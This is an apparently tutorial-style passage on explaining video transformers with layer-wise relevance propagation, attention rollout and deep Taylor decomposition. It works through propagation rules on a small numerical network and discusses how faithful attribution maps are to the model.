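# Layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition for explaining video transformers

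## Video transformers and what an attribution map claims

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a neural network's output. It takes the score that a classifier gives to a class, such as "archery", and passes it backward through the network, layer by layer, until every region of the input has a share. These shares form an attribution map. Researchers derived many of the formulas for the backward pass from a theory called deep Taylor decomposition. Both appeared in the 2010s, when most image classifiers were convolutional networks, which slide small filters over a picture. Since 2021, many video classifiers have been transformers, a design that came from language processing. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to mix information between distant parts of the input, and the older formulas don't cover it. What an attribution map can mean depends on how the model processes a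 clip, so this section covers that first.

### From clip to tokens

A transformer works on a list of vectors called tokens. TimeSformer, one of the earliest video transformers without convolution, makes its tokens by cutting frames into patches. In *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?*, Bertasius, Wang and Torresani (2021) set the default input to 8 frames of 224 × 224 pixels and the patch size to 16 × 16 pixels. Each frame then yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches, and the clip yields 8 × 196 = 1,568. A patch holds 768 numbers (256 pixels in three colours). The model multiplies them by a learned matrix to get the token, then adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position in the frame and in the clip. An additional token, called the class token or [CLS], brings the total to 1,569. It doesn't represent a patch. It starts as a learned vector, and each block updates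 it with information from the other tokens.

*ViViT* (Arnab, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) cuts the clip into tubelets, small patches that extend over a few consecutive frames, and turns each tubelet into one token. The usual input is 32 frames, so tubelets of 16 by 16 pixels and two frames give 16 × 14 × 14 = 3,136 tokens, plus one if the model has a class token.

These choices limit what an attribution map can show. A map with one number per tubelet cannot show how relevance differs between the tubelet's two frames. By default, TimeSformer takes every 32nd frame, so a map of its input excludes the 31 frames between samples. Published accuracies are also averages over several passes (three crops of the clip for TimeSformer, usually four shorter clips for ViViT), whereas an attribution map explains the score from a single pass.

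### One transformer block

The tokens go through a stack of blocks with the same structure, 12 of them in the base-sized models. Write $z_i$ for token $i$ as it enters a block. The block first normalises it: layer normalisation (LN) shifts and rescales the numbers inside each token to a standard mean and spread. Three learned matrices then turn the normalised token into a query, a key and a value:

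$$q_i = W_Q\,\mathrm{LN}(z_i), \qquad k_i = W_K\,\mathrm{LN}(z_i), \qquad v_i = W_V\,\mathrm{LN}(z_i).$$

The query of one token and the key of another determine how strongly the first draws on the second. The value is what it draws. For every pair the block computes the product of query and key, divides it by the square root of the vectors' length $d$, and applies a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights with sum one:

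$$\alpha_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad s_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j.$$

The $\alpha_{ij}$ are the attention weights, and $s_i$ is the attention output for token $i$. A block does all this several times in parallel, in 12 "heads" with matrices of their own in the base-sized models. It joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one more matrix, $W_O$. Then it adds the token it started from, a step known as the residual connection:

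$$z'_i = z_i + W_O\,[s_i^{(1)}, \dots, s_i^{(12)}], \qquad z_i^{\text{new}} = z'_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_i)).$$

The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward layers) consists of two linear layers with a nonlinear function between them. It processes each token separately, so attention is the only part of the block that moves information between tokens. This is why so many people have tried to use attention weights directly as explanations.

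After the last block, the model needs one vector for the whole clip. TimeSformer takes the class token and feeds it to a small classifier. ViViT takes the class token if there is one and otherwise averages all the tokens. Some newer models, including the soccer models examined in *SoccerLens* (Elsharkawi, Sait and colleagues, 2026), instead use a learned probe, a query that belongs to no patch and collects information from all of them at the end. The classifier then gives each class a score, and attribution methods usually explain this score before it is converted to a probability. An attribution method has to start from wherever the model reads that score, so a method that starts from the class token's attention row can't be applied to a model that has no class token and averages instead.

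### Attending over space and time

In joint attention, every token attends to every token in every frame, which means 1,569 comparisons for one TimeSformer patch. The total number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens. A base-sized ViViT with joint attention and a class token computes about 1.4 billion attention weights per clip across all heads and blocks.

Most designs separate attention over space from attention over time. In each block of TimeSformer's divided attention, a patch first attends to the patches at the same position in other frames, and then, with fresh queries, keys and values, to the patches in its own frame. This takes 206 comparisons per patch, compared with 1,569 for joint attention. Arnab and colleagues describe a similar design, factorised self-attention, which attends over space before time and has no class token. Their factorised encoder uses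 a separate transformer for each stage. The first summarises each time step in a single vector, and the second relates these vectors to one another, so everything a time step contributes to the score passes through one vector.

Windowed attention instead limits each token to attending within a local window. *Video Swin Transformer* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2021) uses much finer tokens, each covering two frames by 4 × 4 pixels, so a 32-frame clip has 50,176 of them. Each token attends only within a box of 8 × 7 × 7 tokens. The next block shifts the boxes by half their size in each direction, so that information can cross the old borders. Information from a distant part of the clip reaches a given token only after several blocks, and the model also merges neighbouring tokens along the way.

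How much a model needs the time axis depends on the data. On Kinetics-400, a set of YouTube clips of human actions, Bertasius and colleagues got 76.9% accuracy with attention only within single frames and 78.0% with divided attention, which also attends across frames. On Something-Something V2, where people handle everyday objects and the classes differ mostly in the motion, the same two designs got 36.6% and 59.5%. So a map that highlights the swimming pool and very little of the swimming may be right about a model trained on Kinetics.

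### Three questions about one score

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines an attribution method as one that assigns each input feature a number for its contribution to a chosen output. In LRP this number is the relevance. Arranged in the shape of the input, the numbers form an attribution map, usually a heatmap with red for regions that raise the output and blue for regions that lower it.

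A region's "contribution", though, can mean its share of the score, where the shares of all regions add up to the whole. It can also mean how the score would change if the region changed slightly, or how far the score falls when the region is removed (the leave-one-out score).

Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. With 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, the prediction is 115,000 dollars. An extra dollar adds about ten times more to the prediction in the second investment than in the first, so the next dollar should go there. But the first investment contributes 105,000 dollars to the prediction, and the second contributes 10,000. Removal agrees with this division because the model is linear, so withdrawing the first investment lowers the prediction by exactly 105,000 dollars.

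The same split occurs in images. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. A map of sensitivity to small changes highlights the flowers because altering those pixels could uncover more of the rooster and raise the score, even though the flowers are not evidence for a rooster.

In a nonlinear model, a feature's share of the score can also differ from the effect of removing that feature. Suppose a clip shows the same decisive gesture in two frames, and the score is 1 if the model detects the gesture in either frame and 0 otherwise. Removing one frame doesn't change the score, so both leave-one-out scores are 0, but removing both frames lowers the score to 0. The two frames' shares must total 1, and half each seems the natural choice, yet no removal changes the score by half. Such repetition is common in video. Ancona and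 colleagues proved more generally, for the five methods they analysed, that attributions match the effect of removal for every possible set of features only if the model behaves linearly, because a single number per feature cannot record how features interact.

They also showed how this affects a ranking of pixels. On a handwritten digit, they removed pixels one by one in the order each map gave. The order from single-pixel removal changed the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the order from integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, did better. Neither map was simply wrong. LRP is designed to divide the score among the inputs, while removal tests, such as the deletion tests common in this field, measure something related but different.

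### Gradient times input

The cheapest attempt at a division multiplies each input value by the derivative of the class score $S_c$ with respect to it:

$$R_i = x_i \,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}.$$

For the two investments, this correctly gives 105,000 and 10,000. For a token, we add up the products over all the numbers in its vector. Computing the whole map takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas removing TimeSformer's patches one at a time takes 1,568 forward passes.

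Gradient times input is exact for a linear model without a constant term. Elsewhere it assumes that the slope at the input holds all the way down to zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives a counterexample in which a function climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the slope is zero, so the attribution is zero, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1. A softmax with nearly all its weight on one token is flat in the same way, so the problem is not unusual in transformers. In larger networks the attributions are also noisy. On Inception V3, a convolutional image classifier, Ancona and colleagues found that all the gradient-based methods they tried, including LRP's basic rule, were poor at predicting even the sign of a contribution. Gradient times input remains the baseline because a method with a more elaborate backward pass should improve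 on it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution map can look right but misrepresent the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that authors often conflate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. A faithful attribution map accurately shows what the score depends on.

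They argue that people should not judge whether a map is faithful, because anyone who could tell by looking would already understand the model and would not need the map. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users make better decisions because the sensible-looking maps accompany correct answers, yet none of the maps shows what the model relied on. Conversely, a faithful map may expose a shortcut that no viewer wants to see, as Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, and it will then look like a bad map.

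Annotators drew boxes around the telling cues in 200 soccer clips, such as the player who takes a throw-in, and Elsharkawi and colleagues measured how well attribution maps from several accurate models agreed with the boxes. No model scored above 50%, even with the most generous boxes. They conclude that the models rely on irrelevant cues. That may be true, but the boxes show what people consider relevant, and a map that misrepresented which cues the model uses would score just as badly. Finding out whether the low agreement comes from the model or the map requires changing the input, for example by covering the player and checking whether the model's score for a throw-in changes.

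Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring how faithful an explanation method is on a given model and task, rather than requiring perfect faithfulness, because any explanation simplifies and will fail on some input. This approach suits video transformers, since results on a convolutional network or a language model may not carry over to them. *There is More to Attention* (2025) takes the more lenient position that explanations which are not strictly faithful may still be useful to end users. That may be true, but an appealing map that isn't faithful is little help to a user who wants to know whether to trust the model.

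### Attention rollout, and what attention weights leave out

Attention weights come free with every forward pass, and the obvious map shows how much weight the class token gives each patch in the last block. By then, however, a token no longer stands for its own patch alone, because every earlier block has mixed in material from elsewhere. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. For each block $\ell$ they average the attention matrix over the heads to get $A_\ell$, mix it half and half with the identity matrix $I$ to account for the residual connection, and multiply the results across all $L$ blocks:

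$$\hat{A}_\ell = \tfrac12 A_\ell + \tfrac12 I, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat{A}_L\,\hat{A}_{L-1}\cdots\hat{A}_1.$$

Rollout uses the class token's row as the attribution map. Consider a model with two blocks, whose input is a class token and two patches, $a$ and $b$. In the first block, the class token splits its attention evenly between $a$ and $b$, while both patches attend only to $b$. In the second, the class token gives 0.8 of its attention to $a$ and 0.2 to $b$. Rollout multiplies the matrices of the two blocks and assigns 0.325 to $a$, 0.425 to $b$ and 0.25 to the class token. It ranks $b$ above $a$, the reverse of the last block's attention, because much of what the class token received from $a$ had come from $b$.

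Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-block text model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and compared the effect on the prediction with the maps. The rank correlation was 0.29 for the last block's raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a larger language model for film reviews, they compared the maps with gradients instead, and both correlations were close to zero (0.09 and 0.13). They warned that the method makes many simplifying assumptions. Video researchers still adopted rollout. Bertasius and colleagues used it to illustrate TimeSformer and judged from the pictures that the model attends to the relevant regions, such as the hand when it is visible. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, this visual judgment is evidence of the maps' plausibility.

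Attention weights do not directly explain a class score, for several reasons. The most basic is that rollout is not class-specific. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that the map is the same whichever class has the highest score, so rollout cannot show why a model chose "pushing" over "pulling". It also cannot show evidence against a class, because attention weights are never negative.

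A token's contribution to the attention output also depends on its value vector, which the attention weight multiplies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the lengths of these vectors in the language model BERT after applying the output matrix. The separator tokens between passages get very large weights, but their vectors are so short that they contribute little. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives a numerical example, in which a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 adds twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1. The vector's direction matters too, because a long vector may point in a direction that has no effect on the class score or lowers it.

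Rollout also omits the rest of the block: the normalisation, the output matrix and the MLP. Its equal split between attention and the residual connection is a convention and isn't derived from the model. Repeated multiplication can also make the rows of the rollout matrix more alike. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) found that the rows grew more alike with depth in transformers that predict a person's age from a table of blood measurements. When the rows are nearly identical, the class token's map is nearly the same as any other token's, so it shows little about what the class token in particular collected. Whether this happens in video transformers would need to be measured separately, but rollout multiplies matrices there in the same way.

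*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) argues that using attention weights is justified when the aim is faithfulness to the architecture. The weights do control how much each token takes from the others, but showing where information travels is different from explaining why a class scored high. One remedy is to weight the attention by its gradient with respect to the class score. *Emoception* (2026) does this for a ViViT model that recognises changes in a game player's arousal, and gives the computation needed to adapt LRP directly as one reason. LRP is more laborious because it propagates the class score itself back through the values, the output matrix and the MLP, with a rule for each.

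## Layer-wise relevance propagation: conservation and the rules

LRP's backward pass distributes each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to how much each contributed. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) sets the output neuron's relevance to the class score and repeats this step down to the pixels.

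A network with two inputs is enough to follow every step. Let the inputs be $a_1 = 2$ and $a_2 = 1$. The two hidden units use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - a_2) = 1, \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2) = 3, \qquad S = 2h_1 + h_2 = 5.$$

The first hidden unit contributed 2 of the output's 5 and the second contributed 3, so these are their relevances. The second unit received 2 from $a_1$ and 1 from $a_2$, so its relevance of 3 splits into 2 and 1. The first unit received 2 from $a_1$ and −1 from $a_2$, a total of 1, so the inputs' shares are 2/1 and −1/1. Multiplying these shares by the unit's relevance of 2 gives 4 and −2. In total, $a_1$ has a relevance of 6 and $a_2$ has a relevance of −1. The negative relevance means that the second input counts against the score.

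In general, neuron $j$ computes a weighted sum $z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j$ of the activations $a_i$ below it, where the constant $b_j$ is its bias. Write $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ for the contribution of neuron $i$ (this $z$ has nothing to do with the tokens $z_i$ of the previous section). The basic rule is then

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j .$$

A convolutional layer is a linear layer that reuses the same weights at every position, so the formula also applies to it. The ReLU needs no separate rule because relevance passes through it unchanged.

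LRP can start from different output scores, and the choice affects the explanation. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a photograph of a passenger car and a locomotive. Propagating the usual raw score for "passenger car" gives both objects positive relevance. The locomotive's relevance becomes negative if LRP starts from the log-odds for that class, because evidence for a rival class lowers the probability of "passenger car".

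### What conservation leaves open

Bach and colleagues define LRP by a constraint and leave the choice of formula open. The relevance in every layer must add up to the class score:

$$S_c = \cdots = \sum_j R_j^{(\ell+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(\ell)} = \cdots = \sum_i R_i^{(0)},$$

where the superscripts count layers from the input upward. This is conservation. It follows if every neuron hands on exactly what it received, as in an electrical circuit, where the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out. In the example, 5 = 2 + 3 = 6 − 1.

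Real networks seldom satisfy the equation exactly, because they have biases. Under the basic rule, the inputs of neuron $j$ together receive $R_j\,(1 - b_j/z_j)$. If the first hidden unit had a bias of 1, its value would be 2 and its relevance 4, but its inputs would receive only 2 in total, because the bias supplied half of the value. A bias of −0.5 would have the opposite effect, giving the unit a relevance of 1 and its inputs a total of 2. One can spread the bias's share over the inputs, or treat each bias as an extra input and include it in the total.

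*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) uses the second approach on VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier, and the relevance totals then match the class score to within rounding error.

Even exact conservation does not determine a unique explanation. Bach and colleagues show this with a deliberately bad rule that distributes relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The rule conserves relevance exactly, but it gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so no input can count as evidence against the prediction.

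A less contrived rule makes the same difficulty plain. The z-plus rule ignores negative contributions altogether:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+}\, R_j, \qquad z_{ij}^+ = \max(0, z_{ij}).$$

In the example, the z-plus rule assigns all of the first hidden unit's relevance of 2 to $a_1$ and still splits the second unit's 3 into 2 and 1. The result is (4, 1), compared with (6, −1) from the basic rule. Both sum to 5, but they give the second input opposite signs. Setting $a_1$ to zero lowers the output from 5 to 1, and setting $a_2$ to zero raises it to 6, so the leave-one-out scores are (4, −1). The basic rule matches the second of these scores but overstates the first, while the z-plus rule matches the first but has the wrong sign for the second.

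*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that some rules can even assign relevance to an input that has no effect on the output. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a_2)$ equals $a_1$ when both inputs are non-negative. With the same inputs as before, the output is 2, and the basic rule correctly assigns (2, 0). The z-plus rule drops the subtracted term and assigns about (1.33, 0.67), so a third of the relevance goes to $a_2$, which doesn't affect the output.

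The VGG-16 results suggest that this matters in practice. For every rule tested except the basic one, the map for the predicted class ranked the pixels almost the same way as the map for the second class. Under these rules, the class enters the calculation only through the output layer, and the layers below redistribute relevance in much the same way for every class. A map can therefore account for a score exactly and still do little to explain why this class scored higher than the next one.

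### The basic rule and gradient times input

It might seem, then, that the basic rule is the one to use. In a ReLU network without biases, however, it is only gradient times input computed in a roundabout way. To see this, write the relevance of each neuron as its activation times a factor, $R_j = a_j c_j$. At the output the factor is 1. If neuron $j$ is active, its activation equals its weighted sum, $a_j = z_j$, so $R_j / z_j$ is just $c_j$. If it is inactive, its relevance is zero and it passes nothing on. The basic rule therefore becomes

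$$R_i = a_i \sum_{j:\, z_j > 0} w_{ij}\, c_j, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c_i = \sum_{j:\, z_j > 0} w_{ij}\, c_j .$$

This is the chain rule for the derivative of the score in a ReLU network. The factor at each input is the gradient, and the relevance is $R_i = x_i\, \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. In the example, the output near the given inputs is $2(a_1 - a_2) + (a_1 + a_2) = 3a_1 - a_2$. The slopes are 3 and −1, and multiplying by the inputs gives (6, −1) again. (Biases don't change the inputs' relevance if $z_j$ includes them. They only take a share of the total.)

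The basic rule thus inherits the weaknesses of gradient times input. For example, an input with the value 0 gets no relevance, however much the model depends on it. Bach and colleagues rescaled images of handwritten digits so that white pixels had the value −1 and black pixels 1, which allowed blank areas to receive relevance. The open top of a "4" then counted strongly as evidence for a 4, because a "9" would have a stroke there.

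The basic rule is also unstable. When the second input of the example is raised from 1 to 1.99, the output is 4.01 and the basic rule gives (6, −1.99). At 2.01 the output is still 4.01, but the first hidden unit has switched off and the rule gives (2, 2.01). The z-plus relevances barely change, from (2.02, 1.99) to (2, 2.01). *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) demonstrates the same jump on a small network that computes the larger of two numbers.

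Deep networks have many such switching points. Samek, Montavon and colleagues fed VGG-16 consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, and the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself. A gradient-based map of such a clip would flicker even where the prediction was steady. VGG-16 takes one frame at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how a model that processes the whole clip would behave, but it does show why few people apply the basic rule to every layer.

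### The other rules

At $a_2 = 1.99$, the first hidden unit has a relevance of only 0.02, and the basic rule turns it into 4 and −3.98. The contributions nearly cancel, so the rule divides by a number close to zero. The **epsilon rule** adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as $z_j$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j .$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ in the lower layer, the unit sends back 0.36 and −0.36 instead. The stabiliser absorbs the rest, so it breaks conservation by design. It absorbs the largest share where contributions are weak or contradictory. With the original inputs and $\epsilon = 1$, the first unit loses half of its relevance and the second loses a quarter, which leaves (3.5, −0.25), a total of 3.25.

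A larger $\epsilon$ also changes the relevance map. On a convolutional ImageNet classifier, Bach and colleagues found that $\epsilon = 0.01$ gave fine-grained maps with much negative relevance, while $\epsilon = 100$ gave coarser and more positive ones. They attribute this to neurons with small sums, which produce many of the negative shares and whose relevance the stabiliser reduces most. They checked only a few images, but in the toy network the second input's relevance also rises with $\epsilon$, reaching zero at $\epsilon = 3$ and becoming positive beyond that. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses $\epsilon = 0.1$ throughout a small ReLU network trained on a chaotic system with three variables. The scores still resembled gradient times input but were smoother.

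The **gamma rule** takes another route and strengthens the positive weights:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'}\,(w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)}\, R_j .$$

The $\gamma$ rule is the basic rule at $\gamma = 0$ and approaches z-plus as $\gamma$ grows. Without biases, it conserves relevance at every setting. *HiLRP* (2026), which applies the rule to vision transformers with $\gamma = 0.25$, says that the choice of $\gamma$ trades visual quality against the balance of signs without affecting validity. By validity it means conservation, which is a weak standard. In the example, the second input has a relevance of −0.33 at $\gamma = 0.25$, zero at 0.5 and 0.33 at 1, while the total stays at 5. Changing $\gamma$ alone therefore changes whether the input looks like evidence for or against the output.

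The **alpha-beta rule** treats positive and negative contributions separately and weights them by hand:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} - \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1,$$

where $z_{ij}^-$ keeps only the negative contributions. (Bach and colleagues write the constraint as $\alpha + \beta = 1$ and let $\beta$ be negative.) A common setting is $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, which sends back one unit of negative relevance for every two of positive. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ the rule reduces to z-plus, which *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) identifies with a separately invented method called Excitation Backprop.

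*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) classifies the rules by how well they conserve total relevance. Gamma conserves it, alpha-beta conserves it only under the constraint above, and epsilon loses a different fraction at each neuron. To conserve relevance, alpha-beta also needs both positive and negative contributions. The second hidden unit in the example has no negative contributions, so with $\alpha = 2$ it would pass back 6 instead of 3 unless the software handled that case separately.

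Gamma, alpha-beta and z-plus all assume that a layer's inputs are positive or zero, as they are after a ReLU. Pixels often aren't, because most models subtract an average colour first. The **bounded rule** for the pixel layer uses the lowest and highest values a pixel can take, $l_i$ and $u_i$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - u_i w_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} \left( x_{i'} w_{i'j} - l_{i'} w_{i'j}^+ - u_{i'} w_{i'j}^- \right)}\, R_j .$$

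The $z^B$ rule measures each pixel from the end of its range that would activate the neuron least. This is the darkest possible value for a positive weight and the brightest for a negative weight. If the inputs in the example can range from 0 to 3, $a_2$ now receives relevance in the first hidden unit for being 1 when it could have been 3, and the result is (3, 2). A map with one number per token doesn't need this rule, because propagation can stop above the pixel layer.

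| Rule in the lower layer | Relevance of $a_1$ | Relevance of $a_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Epsilon, $\epsilon = 1$ | 3.5 | −0.25 | 3.25 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 0.25$ | 5.33 | −0.33 | 5 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 4.67 | 0.33 | 5 |
| Z-plus | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Bounded, range 0 to 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Leave-one-out score, for comparison | 4 | −1 | 3 |

### Computing relevance with a modified backward pass

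Every rule above except alpha-beta with $\beta > 0$ can be computed in the same four steps, which Montavon and colleagues set out for z-plus. The first step runs the activations forward through a copy of the layer that has the rule's weights, which gives the denominators. The second divides each upper neuron's relevance by its denominator. The third sends these ratios backward through the copy, as one would a gradient, and the fourth multiplies the result by the activations. In the lower layer of the example, the copy for z-plus has the weights (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the denominators are 2 and 3. The relevances are also 2 and 3, so both ratios are 1. The backward step gives (2, 1), and multiplying by the inputs gives (4, 1).

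The epsilon rule only adds a constant to the denominators, and the bounded rule combines three copies of the layer with different weights. The alpha-beta rule with a nonzero $\beta$ takes one pass for positive contributions and one for negative contributions. Any deep learning library already provides the forward and backward functions for a convolution, so the programmer only has to change the weights.

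LRP resembles backpropagation with altered derivatives. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, write it as a product of modified gradient matrices, one for each layer. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP over the graph of operations that the deep learning library records for differentiation, which avoids rewriting the model layer by layer.

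The drawback is that a layer that keeps its ordinary gradient by mistake raises no error. *HiLRP* describes this happening with a normalisation layer whose output stays the same when its input is scaled up or down. Gradient times input across such a layer always sums to zero, so one overlooked layer wiped out the total relevance of each token and corrupted the maps below it. Conservation is therefore a useful check on the code, because a total that differs from the class score by more than the biases and stabilisers can explain suggests a bug.

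LRP takes about as much computation as a gradient. Samek, Montavon and colleagues measured about three times the computation of a forward pass. On VGG-16 they produced 204 LRP maps per second, compared with 5.8 for integrated gradients and 2.4 for covering the image one patch at a time.

### Different rules at different depths

Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, recommend using different rules at different depths of a convolutional network. They use the basic rule only at the very top, where the remaining function is simple, and the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and the highest convolutions. They use gamma or alpha-beta in the lower convolutions and the bounded rule at the pixels. The sign of a single pixel's effect is hard to determine because many nonlinear layers separate the pixel from the score. A rule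 that favors positive contributions assigns relevance to whole groups of pixels without resolving that sign. Signs are more reliable near the output, and they carry the information that separates one class from another. This fits the VGG-16 result, in which only the basic rule distinguished the top two classes well.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that such mixtures are more faithful in practice than any single rule, but there are exceptions. Samek, Arras and colleagues used z-plus for the whole image part of a network that answers questions about pictures of simple shapes, because it had scored better there than a mixture. They also report that z-plus is too unselective on ordinary image classifiers, and that epsilon worked well throughout a convolutional network for text. Even among image classifiers, Montavon and colleagues preferred alpha-beta with $\beta = 1$ for one network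 and z-plus for a deeper one.

They advise trying several rules on a new model and keeping the combination that does best in a deletion test. This is sensible, but the winning score is then not independent evidence of faithfulness, so a fair comparison needs clips or a test not used to choose the rules. Choosing by eye is worse because it favors maps that look plausible, whether or not they are faithful.

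None of this experience transfers directly to transformers, because their layers mostly receive inputs of both signs. When an input is negative, strengthening a positive weight amplifies a negative contribution, so the gamma rule no longer works as intended. Bach and colleagues called their rules heuristic and left open whether the proportional split has an analytical justification. They also worried that working one layer at a time might send relevance into a dead end in a lower layer, where it would scatter at random. Deep Taylor decomposition addresses the lack of analytical justification by deriving rules from an expansion of each neuron around a root point.

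## Deep Taylor decomposition and how much it justifies

Taylor's theorem approximates a function near a chosen point by taking the function's value there and adding, for each input, the slope times the distance that input has moved. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) used this approximation to derive propagation rules that earlier work had chosen by trial and error. Later authors cite this derivation as a reason to trust LRP's maps.

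### Why each layer gets its own expansion

Suppose the score $f$ is zero at some input $\tilde{x}$. Expanding around that input gives

$$f(x) = \sum_i \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x=\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ collects the higher-order terms. The sum divides the score among the inputs, so each term can serve as one input's relevance. The point $\tilde{x}$ is the root point. For a photograph classified as "building", Montavon and colleagues suggest the same photograph with the building blurred. The two pictures differ only at the building, so only the building can receive relevance.

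One such expansion could in principle explain a whole network, but it is hard to do well. Finding a nearby root point takes an iterative search that evaluates the network at every step and may fail. Deep networks also have roots that are too close to the input to be useful, because a change too small to see can reduce a class score to zero. Most of the terms in $\varepsilon$ involve several pixels at once, and there is no obvious way to divide them among those pixels.

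Montavon and colleagues tried the direct approach on a small network that takes two handwritten digits side by side as input and outputs 100 if one of them is a 0, 1, 2 or 3. The resulting map assigned most of its relevance to the correct digit but didn't account for a large part of the output.

A single neuron is a much simpler function than the whole network, so deep Taylor decomposition starts at the output and treats each neuron's relevance as a function of the activations in the layer below. It finds a root point of that function, expands around it, and gives each lower neuron its first-order term. A lower neuron's relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the neurons in the layer above. Each upper neuron has its own root point, so a single relevance map depends on many root points.

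### The z-plus rule, step by step

Take one ReLU neuron whose relevance is its activation times a positive constant $c$:

$$R = c\,\max\Big(0, \sum_i a_i w_i + b\Big), \qquad a_i \ge 0, \quad b \le 0.$$

The inputs are non-negative because they come from ReLUs in the layer below. The derivation also needs a bias that is zero or negative. Suppose the neuron is active. A root point is then any set of inputs at which $R$ just reaches zero. To find one, shrink all the inputs with positive weights by the same factor and leave the others alone:

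$$\tilde{a}_i = \begin{cases} (1-t)\,a_i & \text{if } w_i > 0,\\ a_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

At $t = 0$ this is the actual input. At $t = 1$ only the negative contributions and the bias remain, so the neuron is off. Somewhere in between, its weighted sum passes through zero. With $z_i^+ = a_i w_i^+$ for the positive contributions, this happens when

$$\sum_i a_i w_i + b - t \sum_i z_i^+ = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{\sum_i a_i w_i + b}{\sum_i z_i^+}.$$

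While the neuron is active, its relevance has the slope $c\,w_i$ with respect to input $i$. Multiplying the slope by the distance from the root point gives, for an input with a positive weight,

$$R_i = c\,w_i\,(a_i - \tilde{a}_i) = c\,t\,z_i^+ = \frac{z_i^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'}^+}\,R.$$

This is the z-plus rule. Inputs with negative weights receive no relevance because their values are the same at the root point as in the actual input. The Taylor expansion has no higher-order terms because the neuron is linear between those two points.

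For example, the first hidden unit of the small network from the previous section computes $\max(0, a_1 - a_2)$ with $a_1 = 2$ and $a_2 = 1$. The output multiplies this by 2, so the unit's relevance is $2\max(0, a_1 - a_2) = 2$. Only $a_1$ has a positive weight, and reducing $a_1$ from 2 to 1 brings the unit's output to zero, so the root point is (1, 1). Multiplying the slopes, 2 and −2, by the distances from the root point, 1 and 0, gives relevances of 2 for $a_1$ and 0 for $a_2$.

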